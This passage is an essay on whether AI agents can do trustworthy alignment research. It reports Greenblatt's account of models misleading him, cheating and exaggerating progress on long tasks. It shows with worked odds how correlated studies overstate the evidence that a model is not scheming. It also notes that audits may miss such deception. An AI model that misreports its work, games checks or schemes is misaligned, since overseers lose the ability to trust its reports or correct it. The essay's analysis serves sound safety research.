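These are one person's observations. Greenblatt works near the limit of what the models can do and often lets them run unsupervised for long periods, so he expects to see more of these problems than most users. He could not always tell whether a model was misleading him or could not do better. Telling the models exactly what counted as cheating reduced the worst cases.

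In a 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Ryan Greenblatt argues that this weakness does less harm to capabilities research, where more of the results can be verified. If so, AI could speed up the development of powerful models more than the work of making them safe. Recent progress has relied on developers testing a model, noticing bad behaviour, tracing it to something in the training and correcting it. Greenblatt expects this to stop working once models are much more capable and people no longer understand what the models are doing.

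### Ten studies and one assumption

Even if every study were sound, someone would still have to combine their findings. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next model is not scheming. All ten assume the persona selection model, a theory of how AI agents behave. A reviewer who treats the papers as independent evidence will be far too confident in their conclusion.

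An example with invented numbers shows how large the mistake can be. Suppose the reviewer initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or misaligned. Ten studies then each give a favourable result, which is twice as likely from a safe model as from a misaligned one. If the studies are independent, each one doubles the odds that the model is safe. The final odds are 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, and the chance of misalignment is about 0.1%.

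Now suppose that all the studies rest on one assumption, which has a 20% chance of being false. If it is false, a misaligned model is as likely to get favourable results as a safe one. The probability that a misaligned model passes n studies, divided by the probability that a safe one does, is then

r = 0.8 × (1/2)ⁿ + 0.2,

and the chance of misalignment is r / (1 + r).

| Favourable studies | Chance of misalignment, independent studies | Chance of misalignment, one shared assumption |
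|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 38% |
| 3 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 3% | 18% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 17% |
| 100 | almost 0 | 17% |

More studies of the same kind can never bring the chance that the model is misaligned below 0.2/1.2, or 16.7%. If the assumption is false, the studies leave the odds even. The assumption starts with a 20% chance of being false, but ten favourable results raise that to about 33%, because a misaligned model would rarely pass all ten if the assumption were true. Half of 33% is about 17%, rather than the 10% that the original 20% would give.

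The risk comes more from the studies sharing an assumption than from the doubt about it. If each of the ten studies had its own assumption, with an independent 20% chance of being false, the chance of misalignment would fall to 0.6%. With two independent assumptions, each used by five studies, it would be about 5%. Testing the single shared assumption until its chance of being false fell from 20% to 5% would have nearly the same effect. A laboratory in this position should stop adding similar studies and either test the assumption or find a method that doesn't need it.

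To be safe, reviewers might give less weight to each AI-written study, say odds of 1.2 to 1 instead of 2 to 1. Ten favourable studies would then leave a 14% chance of misalignment, which is close to the right answer. But agents can easily produce many more studies, and after 100 favourable ones the same rule would put the chance at about one in 80 million, when it should still be about 17%.

In practice, the reviewer doesn't know which assumptions the studies share. Bowkis and colleagues point out that the agents share training, the human reviewers share some biases, and the studies share methods. Papers can be dependent as a group even if every pair of them is independent. The dependence can also appear suddenly. If a new model learned to influence its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would fail at once. Safety engineers sometimes draw a network of the dependencies between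 their pieces of evidence, but it includes only the ones somebody has thought of. Having an agent pick a few key papers would make the evidence easier to combine, but reviewers would have to trust the agent's choice.

In his reply to *Alignment is not solved*, Pfau argues that human science is reliable because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise one another, not because each researcher has excellent judgement. If one model or a few similar ones did most of the research, the field would lose that protection.

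Models tend to be wrong together. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of three leading developers' models on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the formula for correlated judges given earlier, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of the questions, compared with 91% for the best single model.

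Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were substantially more correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. All three studies used questions with known answers, and nobody has measured the correlation for judgements about alignment research.

### What would settle the disagreement

Both sides regard the alignment of superintelligence as unsolved. Leike expects that work on models people no longer understand will feel like improving a score that nobody can inspect or fully trust. The two sides disagree about whether people can first build a trustworthy AI researcher of about human level. Leike and Carlsmith think people can evaluate its work much as they evaluate their colleagues' work. Carlsmith adds that people have more evidence about how their colleagues work than about how AI does, for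 example that colleagues are mostly trying to do good research. Bowkis and colleagues expect evaluators to miss serious errors even at this level.

Leike's plan allows agents to propose many bad ideas as long as later checks remove them, so evidence about those checks matters more than the gap Baig and colleagues found between models and researchers on TASTE. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a contest in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team looks for them with AI help. If the second team found nearly all of the errors, Leike's case would be stronger, though the contest might not test for mistakes that nobody would think to plant.

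Another proposal is to give people without expertise a research problem that experts have recently solved, along with AI agents to help them, and see how often they reach the right answer. This would test the whole process, including the small choices that Pfau worries about. To check whether errors are correlated, a separate group of people could repeat a random sample of studies done by agents. Replication and filtering would work roughly as Leike hopes if the failures were scattered, but the example of the ten studies would be closer to the truth if they clustered around a few shared assumptions.

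It would also help to know how well audits predict behaviour in difficult work. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best audit result of the Anthropic models Leike discusses, and is one of the two models Greenblatt found misleading. Both accounts can be right, because an audit that looks for blackmail or deception in staged scenarios may not detect a model that exaggerates its progress on a long research task. Developers could have experts check a sample of such tasks for each new model and compare the results with its audit score. A close match would support Leike's use of audits as a measure of progress.

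Greenblatt has made forecasts that will provide some evidence by April 2027. He gave about a 70% chance that the problems he described would be greatly reduced within a year, on tasks as demanding for the new models as his were for the old ones. But he thought it very likely that similar behaviour would persist on the tasks that are hardest to check, where experts often disagree and checking the work may be almost as hard as doing it.
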